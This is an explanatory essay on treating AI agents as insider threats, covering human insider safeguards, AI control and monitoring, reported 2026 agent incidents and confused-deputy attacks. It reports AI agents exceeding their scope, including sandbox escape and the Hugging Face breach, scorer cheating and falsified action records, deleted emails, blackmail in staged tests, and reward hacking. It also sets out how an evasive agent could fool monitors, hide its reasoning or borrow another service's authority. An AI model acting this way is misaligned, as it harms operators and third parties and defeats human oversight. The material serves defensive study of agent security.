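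Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole about $53.7 million from the city between 1990 and 2012. She opened a bank account in the city's name, moved public money into it, and wrote false invoices from the state to explain the transfers. Her job already gave her control of the city's accounts, so she didn't need to break into anything. Annual audits missed the theft for two decades. In 2011 a colleague covering for her during a long absence asked the bank for all the city's statements and found an account she didn't recognise.

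Tighter permissions would have helped in Dixon, since nobody should control a city's accounts alone. But the city would still have needed somebody to pay its bills, and a colleague exposed the theft after seeing a document that Crundwell normally handled.

### Safeguards for people, applied to software

Employers therefore use other safeguards alongside access controls. The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022), from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends least privilege and separation of duties, along with attention to hiring, workplace grievances, incentives and baselines of normal behaviour.

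Opinions differ on how far companies should apply their safeguards for people to AI agents. In CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), Jakkal, a senior security executive at Microsoft, wants to extend to agents the protection that companies have long applied to people. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, accepts that some controls will be similar but advises against treating agents as "synthetic employees". In *The New Insider* (2026), written for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, Sarig lists four assumptions that made human insiders manageable: each person has one identity, works at human speed, faces personal consequences and behaves predictably. He thinks all four fail for agents, but the safeguards, considered individually,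 hold up somewhat better than that suggests.

Employers can vet an agent more extensively than a job candidate. They can't put a candidate through ten thousand simulated invoices, but they can test an agent this way, then repeat the test with only the supplier's name changed to see whether the agent favours certain suppliers. This testing is much less useful if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves well until it ends, and the results may no longer apply once the provider updates the model.

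**References** also carry over, and in principle they are more informative for a model than for a clerk, because one model may be working for thousands of companies at once, while a clerk has only a few former employers. Trouble at any of those companies is evidence for the rest, but it is hard to get anyone to report it. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* repeats a claim by Axios's sources that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than they had disclosed. If that is right, most of the incidents that references should cover have not been disclosed.

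Employers use salary and good treatment to make theft less tempting, but this doesn't work on an agent, which draws no salary. An agent also has no debts and no resentment about a missed promotion, so it lacks some common human motives for theft. The nearest equivalent to an incentive is the training that shaped the model, which the company deploying it usually doesn't control. The Indian Express quotes Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, as saying that training models to attain results often leads to "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was for.

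**Fear of dismissal or prosecution** also fails as a safeguard, and could backfire. A company can switch an agent off, but nobody has shown that the threat of shutdown deters agents from misconduct. It might instead encourage concealment, since some models in tests have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown. JPMorgan Chase wants a named person to be accountable for every agent. This gives that person a reason to supervise carefully, but the fear then falls on the supervisor rather than on the agent choosing the actions.

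The slow pace of human work used to protect employers without anyone planning it. A dishonest clerk can enter only so many false invoices in an afternoon, while an agent could enter thousands. But software controls can protect employers better than human slowness did. A payment system can hold the agent to twenty payments a day without exception, and an operator can freeze the agent halfway through a task, which employers cannot do to a clerk.

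**Colleagues' reports**, which ended the Dixon fraud, mostly fail against an agent because nobody shares an office with it and it takes no holidays during which someone else would do its work. An honest supplier will complain if a payment is missing, but one that is paid for work it never did has no reason to. People who review the agent's work can partly replace colleagues if they look at more than the agent's own account of it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies supervise their coding agents. The agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why, and the researchers warn that even sharp reviewers tend to go along with the explanation.

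**Behavioural baselines** can also be applied to agents, with better data than for employees but a new weakness. A company can record every call an agent makes, whereas recording everything a person does would be intrusive and probably illegal. But an agent's habits can change overnight, while a person's change gradually. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis notes that when a company swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with the old one's behaviour until somebody updates the rules. A baseline also won't reveal a false contractor whom the agent has paid since its first week, because those payments are part of the baseline.

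Overall, safeguards that measure or mechanically restrain an insider work better on software than on people, but those that rely on the insider having something to lose work worse. Programmes for human insiders use both kinds, so a company that applies only their access controls to its agents gets less protection than the same controls give it against staff.

### Adding judgement to permissions

People who hold this view keep the permissions and add other measures. A research field called AI control studies how to combine such measures, assuming that the model may be trying to defeat them.

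Most proposals put behavioural monitoring first. JPMorgan Chase suggests watching for agents that query databases their task doesn't require or open more customer records than they need. This should catch an agent that explores beyond its task. But the false maintenance payment involves neither pattern, so detecting it would require another clue, such as a contractor whose invoices never vary.

Review can also come too late to prevent harm. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, OpenAI reviews almost all of its internal coding agents' traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. Anthropic's risk scores can arrive after a reviewer has approved the code. A half-hour delay is tolerable for a draft report, but an instant bank transfer would go through before the review.

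Human approval requires a person to judge an action before it happens. JPMorgan Chase would set the level of approval by the action's consequences and whether anyone can reverse it. It would prohibit some actions, require one or two approvals for others, and let the rest proceed. A reviewer can handle only so many alerts in a day. The bank acknowledges that human review has practical limits, and suggests checking approvers' own records for signs of rubber-stamping. Approval adds little if the approver sees only what the agent has written. Before approving a change to a supplier's bank details, for example, a useful approver would ring the supplier on the number in the original contract.

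Independent checking applies the same idea after the agent has acted. Someone compares the agent's records with evidence from another source, such as the visitors' book for the day of the supposed repair. A second model could do some of this checking, though a model of the same kind may share the first one's faults.

All of these measures work better when actions can be reversed, because there is more time for them to work. If the payment system holds every transfer to a new vendor for two days, a monitor that runs half an hour late still leaves more than 47 hours to cancel. Companies can also protect records by keeping old versions, so that deleting an entry only hides it. The drawback of holding payments is that they arrive later, and some suppliers will not wait.

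### Guardian Agents and the opaque supervisor

Microsoft's answer to the shortage of human attention is to have AI agents do the supervising. Project Perception, which it announced in July 2026, used three kinds of agent against outside attackers. As TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* explains, red agents probe for weaknesses, blue agents investigate threats, and green agents make repairs. On 19 October Microsoft extended the system to a company's own agents under the name Guardian Agents. It works roughly as follows:

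1. Sensors on accounts, data, devices, networks and cloud services find the company's agents, and the system gives each one an identity and a set of policies.
2. The system combines those signals into a risk estimate that changes as the agent works. The estimate covers what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or company intended.
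3. Blue and green agents supervise the work and respond as the risk rises.
4. Enforcement points apply the response. They may block writing while still allowing reading, narrow the data within reach, demand approval from a person, or stop the agent.

In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them, which is a more selective response than a fixed rule would give.

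The objection is that a company has put a second opaque system in charge of the first. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* asks who will oversee the Guardian Agents, which Microsoft claims will "watch and moderate every action of every agent, before it happens, 24/7". Nadella had himself warned against relying on models to supervise models. Inc. Russia reports that Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thinks a malicious model may suspect that another model is monitoring it and try to deceive the monitor. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis.

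Microsoft's defenders can point out that the models only inform a decision, which conventional software enforces within limits set by the company using the agents. If an evasive agent fools its guardian completely, it should still have only the permissions it already had, as it would at a company without Guardian Agents. That reply is sound as long as the company hasn't granted broader permissions because it expected the guardian to catch any misuse, but companies are under pressure to do so because broader permissions are convenient.

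Shi, Du and colleagues propose a formula that shows where the opacity enters. They would permit an action $a$ only if trust exceeds risk by a sufficient margin:

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R(a)} \ge \theta$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the information the agent is acting on, $T_I$ is trust in its intention, $R(a)$ is the damage the action could do, and $\theta$ is a threshold. A high ratio lets the action proceed, an intermediate one sends it to a person, and a low one blocks it. Suppose a monitor scores a $3,100 payment at 0.9 for each kind of trust and 0.5 for risk. The ratio is 1.62, which is above a threshold of 1.5. An evasive agent that pays the false contractor after a year of good conduct would presumably receive the same scores. The arithmetic is transparent, but setting $T_I$ requires a reliable measure of intention, which permissions also lacked.

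Gallot seems to recognise this. In Business Today's *AI models cannot be trusted*, she argues that security systems can already observe what agents do, and should increasingly be able to examine why they do it and whether the reason fits the task. She says this will require more transparency into the model itself. Goodfire, one of the companies working on this, sells small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which Inc. Russia describes as harder to fake than outward behaviour. That is an improvement, but it is still less certain than a payment limit.

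However, doing without AI supervisors may not be realistic. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and still had doubts about whether to believe the AI's findings. Specialists carried out this single investigation weeks after the attack, whereas Guardian Agents are supposed to check each action before it takes effect.

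Windows Central reported in October that Project Perception was still not widely available, so there is little independent evidence of how it performs. Infobae's *Lamentablemente, los modelos más avanzados no son confiables* (2026) notes that Microsoft invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic while urging customers to buy its supervision instead of relying on those two companies' supervision.

### Withholding the authority

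The strictest version of this view holds that if a permission check cannot judge purpose, and neither people nor models can judge it reliably, an agent should not have any authority whose misuse would be irreversible. The agent may read, draft, compare and recommend, but someone else must make any payment.

JPMorgan Chase took a position close to this in October 2026. On the bank's earnings call of 13 October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that it would not let in just any outside agent, because the risk to clients and to the bank was too great. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said. The bank then confirmed that it already blocked outside agents from operating retail customers' accounts. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), these agents can still read some data, such as balances, through a connecting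 service like Plaid, but they can't send money or pay bills.

The decision is weaker support for the strict version than it first appears. A bank spokeswoman explained it to CNBC by saying that it is unsafe for third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in as them. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, made a similar complaint in NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*, and added that customers should consider what happens if an agent with their credentials does something they didn't intend. Neither argued that agents should never move money, and the bank refused authority only to agents that other companies control. It already runs its own agents internally, plans to offer them to customers, and is testing a tool called Smart Cash that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn a better return.

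A bank that blocks outside agents also has money at stake. Bank shares fell in September after Muse, an agent from Meta, topped the download charts, because investors worried that agents would move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. Blocking the agents keeps those deposits at the bank for longer. The bank's security concern may still be sincere, but its financial interest makes the refusal poor evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

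The rule prevents customers from having an outside agent pay a bill on time or move idle savings, and the bank has given no date for safeguards that would allow it. The same rule would limit the accounts-payable agent less, because it could still read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments for a clerk to release. Reviewing twenty payments a day at five minutes each would take the clerk an hour and forty minutes. At ten seconds each, the clerk would save most of that time but would probably no longer be checking the payments.

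An agent that cannot make payments can still do irreversible harm. If it is allowed to read suppliers' bank details and email suppliers, it can send one supplier's details to another, and the company cannot take that email back.

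## Whether today's agents evade controls deliberately or overreach

Under the two views so far, companies should plan for an agent that may be working against its operator. A third view is that they should mostly plan for a more ordinary problem, in which companies give agents much more access than their tasks require and the agents do damage by trying too hard to finish a job. A company that concentrates on scheming may install an elaborate second reviewer but leave the first agent with the finance director's password.

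### The case for fixing ordinary access first

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Yue, a director at Meta. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and that Yue had given it a safety instruction. The software left that instruction out when it summarised the older part of their conversation to save space. Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW" and similar pleas. After the deletions the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and saved a rule against bulk email operations without approval.

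The agent had permission to delete email and lost the instruction not to, which is enough to explain the deletions without scheming. A permission that covered reading and labelling but not deleting would have prevented every deletion. The rule the agent saved for itself is a weaker fix because it is another instruction that the agent may not follow.

Mishaps like this are probably far more common than schemes, and the remedies are well understood. Most of the problems NIST drew from public comments on agent identity were of this kind. Defences against scheming cost more and are harder to test, because no company has an agent confirmed to be scheming. An extra reviewer also slows legitimate work every day, while removing an unused permission takes almost no effort.

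Some evidence supports this view. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it.

Instructions also seem to matter a great deal. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers could cut the rate to less than 1% of the original. If better instructions can prevent that much misconduct, the model was presumably not very committed to it.

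### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case, and it contains evidence for both sides of the argument. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the public internet or communicate with one another.

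Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since there are 198 that no model has ever solved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and they rarely gave up.

About 700 agents took part, starting with access that OpenAI had given them. Their permission to install software packages from a shared service also let them leave messages there for one another. When a network control blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, the agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in the same service. Another agent found 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. Agents used credentials like these, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service and to download four private code repositories.

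Some controls held, such as those in Hugging Face's systems that denied one agent's requests for stored secrets. OpenAI's monitoring also partly worked. On 27 June a security tool alerted the company to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the package service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The compromise of Hugging Face's live systems began four days later. OpenAI connected the compromise to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

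The third view explains part of this well. Many runs shared one credential for the package service, and in June agents used it to gain administrator access. But OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, before the attack, and the agents found another way out. Better credential management would have closed one route without stopping the attack, because the enforcement itself had flaws that these agents were good at finding.

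METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' written reasoning. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI analysis found that 97 were interested in the program that would score their work and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. METR had little time to check these classifications. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

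The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious.

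At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contain falsified records of the agent's actions. These falsifications all appear to be small tests. In every case METR saw, the agent said it tampered to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

The Hugging Face agents used evasive methods: they worked around controls and tried to hide their cheating, at least from the scorer. Whether they pursued a goal OpenAI did not want depends on how one describes the goal, because OpenAI wanted them to pass the test, but not by cheating. Still, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, so it would be wrong to call their behavior simple eagerness.

 

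On balance, the Hugging Face attack looks like overreach that came to use evasive methods, which is not very reassuring. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one.

### The rest of the record

Other cases have come out since, often late. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The first reports under that framework covered six incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents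 of agents going rogue*, 2026). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened non-public files, though no patient records were found. The Macedonian news site Denar, in *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, dates the incident to June and says Australia's prime minister announced a forensic investigation into whether it had affected other government systems.

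Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The newest case is the hardest to explain as eagerness. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of its context, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Secretly copying someone's email does not obviously help to finish any task. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as suspecting a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, though it is uncertain. One set of unused scripts with a plausible innocent cause is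 weak evidence of a hostile aim.

| Incident (2026) | How the agent got access | What is known of its aim | Which controls held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Granted access | No sign of an aim opposed to the user's | Instructions in the conversation failed |
| Medicare portal | Defeated enforcement | Unclear | The portal's access controls failed |
| Hugging Face | Granted access, credentials it was never given, and defeated enforcement | Passing a test, by cheating if necessary | Isolation and network controls failed; permissions on some stored secrets held |
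| German wiki | Posted on an outside website | Unclear | Confinement to the intended environment failed |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Breached three organisations | Apparently the assigned security test | Separation of the test from real systems failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests | Unclear | The decision not to release it held |
| Email-copying scripts | None, since the scripts never ran | Unknown; perhaps a side effect of training | The incident did not test any |

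Excessive permissions fully explain only the first row. In the more serious cases, agents got past a control or left the environment meant to contain them, and narrower permissions would have helped less. The table probably exaggerates how typical those cases are, because smaller incidents, such as a deleted inbox, seldom lead to a government inquiry. It also relies heavily on cases involving OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November, and Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting out of bounds. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and says the whole industry faces similar risks.

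METR's catalogue draws on a wider range of material, including 21 incidents from Anthropic's documentation of its models and 18 from METR's evaluations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores overreach and deception separately. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

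One of those agents accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its estimate so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity found signs associated with "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". METR does not conclude from such cases that agents have coherent long-term goals or are plotting against their developers. But deception accompanied overreach in more than half of these incidents, while the third view tends to treat deception as a separate and more distant problem.

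### Staged tests

Before 2026, most of the evidence for deliberate evasion came from invented situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many of the models blackmailed him.

Critics replied that the researchers had written a scenario with an obvious outcome. It showed the model the compromising email and closed off most of the harmless ways to reach its goal. Anthropic itself acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. The study showed that models could choose harmful actions that nobody had asked for, but it could not show how often they would do so in real workplaces.

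Later that year OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested models for scheming, by which they meant hidden misalignment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests of several leading models. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to any test that researchers design to bring out bad behaviour, and METR leaves such tests out of its catalogue.

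The incidents of 2026 are partial evidence against the critics' view, because nobody at OpenAI wrote a scenario that called for the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the incidents happened largely in training and testing, often with safeguards off, so they do not show how agents behave in an accounts department.

A newer simulation has the same limitation. In it, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assigned scope.

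The newer model was therefore more than four times as likely to complete the attack under those conditions. It may have been more willing to attempt the attack, or better at finishing what it attempted. Either way, the risk to access controls is greater, but the completion rate alone does not establish the model's aim.

### Whether motive matters to the defender

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has an overdue invoice from an unapproved vendor, so it marks the vendor as approved and pays. An evasive agent could do the same to pay a fake contractor. A control that fails to stop the first agent will also fail to stop an equally capable evasive agent, so every case of overreach reveals a weakness that an evasive agent could use. The company can fix that weakness without knowing which kind of agent it has.

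The reverse does not follow. A control may stop an overreaching agent only because that agent makes a lot of noise. Let $p$ be the chance that one forbidden attempt raises an alert that somebody acts on, and let $n$ be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent,

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being caught, an agent that tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting caught, while one that studies the rules first and tries three times has about a 14% chance. An evasive agent would also look for attempts with a lower $p$, so 14% overstates the chance of catching it.

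The Hugging Face agents were extremely noisy. California counted about 17,600 attack actions in its complaint, according to Centrum.cz. Agents gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this in early July because the agents had overloaded the service until it crashed. A quieter agent with the same access would not have caused the crash that led OpenAI to investigate.

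An agent's motive also affects how far a successful fix can be trusted. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, better instructions reduced infrastructure attacks about a hundredfold, but the models were apparently trying to pass a test. An agent with its own aim could use the same instructions to learn which actions to hide.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning will similarly be less useful against an agent that expects someone to read it and can leave out any plan to cheat. It would probably have worked well in July, since the agents openly described their plans to cheat. They tampered with records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI is now expanding this kind of monitoring.

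The third view is right about what to do first. Narrow permissions, separate credentials, isolation and spending limits all help against both kinds of agent, and a company that lacks them should add them before trying anything more elaborate. The complaint about diverted effort applies only to measures useful mainly against evasion, such as surprise tests or checking an agent's records against evidence it cannot influence. Whether these are worth paying for depends on what the agent can do before anyone notices. A company whose agent drafts replies to customers can reasonably skip most of them, but if the agent can change suppliers' bank details, one well-hidden action could cost more than the checks.

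### What would tell the two apart

One useful experiment is to remove the obstacle and see whether the misconduct stops. OpenAI's data approximate this experiment. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is strong evidence that being stuck on a task drove most of the behaviour, because an agent with an independent aim would have had reason to join the discussion whatever its task was.

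Researchers could test for deliberate evasion by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the agent has reason to think it is being watched. An overreaching agent may cut corners in both cases. Misconduct that appears only when the agent expects no scrutiny suggests evasion, although an agent that has learned to please a scorer might show the same pattern. The test also depends on the agent believing the researchers' cues about whether it is being watched.

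Concealment is better evidence of deliberate evasion when it no longer helps the agent with its task. Denar quotes David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and former team leader at Anthropic, as saying that newer systems hide what they did because honesty would keep them from their goal. If that is the whole explanation, an agent should admit what it did once the score is final and the truth can no longer hurt it. An agent that keeps lying has some other reason, or at least a habit that a company should treat as if it were a reason.

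Training records can also help show whether an agent is evading controls deliberately or overreaching. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for exploiting the test environment, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. In one such task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button to do so. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time, and received a reward. A history like this makes overreach the more likely explanation, though the resulting habits may not stay confined to assigned tasks.

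Outsiders rarely see this evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation of the July attack did not cover the last two questions. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has recorded 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

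Better disclosure would also leave one bias in place, because companies can only disclose what they notice. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of every 1,000 incidents are overreach and 200 are evasion, and that companies notice 90% of the overreach but only 5% of the evasion. They would then know about 720 cases of overreach and 10 of evasion. A reader of those 730 reports would conclude that evasion made up about 1% of incidents, when it made up 20%.

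## Confused deputies: borrowing another program's authority

An agent that lacks a permission can sometimes get around this by sending a request to a program that has it. The accounts-payable agent cannot open the payroll database, but it is allowed to call the reporting service, which can. A program becomes a *confused deputy* when it uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks that authority. The term comes from a short paper about a compiler, and the incident in that paper resembles the case of an evasive agent more closely than most of what researchers have since written about AI.

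### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a protected directory called SYSX. Customers could run it, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
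2. Hardy and his colleagues wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in its own directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
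5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, found that it covered the file, and opened it. The debugging output overwrote the bills.

Neither the customer nor the compiler broke an access rule, since the customer had permission to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro say the compiler was at fault because it used its authority over the billing file for the wrong purpose.

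The obvious repairs don't work very well. The compiler could reject any file name that mentions SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but other files were sensitive too. A narrower license, covering only (SYSX)STAT, would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when his team added the license. The last time he wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen ANDs and ORs.

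He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Miller and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building without keys, where doors open for anyone entitled to enter. A program that handles requests from others under this arrangement will eventually use the wrong authority for a file.

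Tymshare first tried a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. This would have protected the bills, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover authority other than file access.

### The agent as deputy and the agent as requester

An AI agent can be either the deputy or the requester. It is the deputy, like the compiler, when an outsider hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent uses its own payment permission to carry it out. As the requester, it is like the customer and knows the name of the file it wants.

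Research on agents mostly treats the agent as the deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text borrows a human user's authority. It assumes that models are "unreliable authorization subjects" but not malicious. Shi, Du and colleagues also address threats from outsiders.

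Input filters don't help against a deliberately evasive agent, because it may know the company's report templates and vocabulary and can make its request look like any other. It can also choose its deputy by trying several services and settling on the one that checks its callers least, whereas a planted instruction works on whichever agent happens to read it.

The agent has many tools through which it could try to borrow authority. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), all created between November 2024 and February 2026. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites another study, of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. A server that doesn't identify its callers can't refuse one for lacking a permission. Internal company services may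 well be stricter than public ones, but the agent needs to find only one lax service.

### Asking the reporting service for payroll

Suppose the accounts-payable agent sends this request:

```
spending_summary(period = "October", category = "staff costs",
                 group_by = "employee")
```

The reporting service accepts the call because the agent has permission to request summaries. The service then queries the payroll database using its own service account. The database checks that account, confirms that it has permission to read payroll, and returns the figures. The service puts them in a table and sends them to the agent.

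*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that fits this closely. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when

$$(\text{requester}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{deputy}, \text{target}) \in R$$

and the deputy opens the target anyway. The framework's own example is an employee who asks an AI agent for everyone's salaries, and an agent that fetches them using administrative access to the personnel database. There the agent is the deputy and a human is the requester. In the accounts-payable case the agent is the requester and the deputy is ordinary software, which could have been running for years before the company bought any agents.

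### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorizes whoever holds it to use that resource. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for a file the customer can already write to. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't direct the compiler to write to it, because a file's name alone grants no access.

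The reporting service could work this way too. The agent would pass it capabilities for the tables it wants summarised, such as invoices and purchase orders. The agent has no capability for payroll, so it could not make the request above. This holds however well the agent knows the system, which is an advantage over rules that depend on the agent not knowing a name.

It doesn't hold if the service has its own capability for payroll and uses it carelessly. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy that tries every capability it has to gain access can become confused again. Capabilities are also hard to adopt in practice because corporate software mostly refers to things by name (table names, web addresses, account numbers). Hardy reports that in some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains.

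Rajani, Garg and Rezk describe a more basic limit of capabilities in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot influence what ends up there or could have written the same contents directly. They prove that capabilities block attacks in which the requester supplies the target, but not attacks in which the deputy already has the target and the requester influences what the deputy writes to it. They call one of these a *value attack*, and suggest that it could represent a malicious database command passed through a web server.

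The accounts-payable agent might carry out a value attack through a payment program that runs overnight. The program pays large invoices that the second agent has approved, sending the money to the bank account in the vendor record. The accounts-payable agent is not allowed to release $14,000, but it is allowed to edit vendor records, so it changes an account number. That night the program uses its own capability for its intended purpose and sends $14,000 to the new account.

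Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance as a remedy. Every value carries a label for the least trusted source that influenced it, and the system won't write a value to a location that this source could not have written to itself. In its full form, this rule prevents every confused-deputy attack in the small programming language they study. Their proofs concern writing, so they don't cover the payroll request, which is about reading. In the payment program, the rule would block any payment to an account number the agent had edited.

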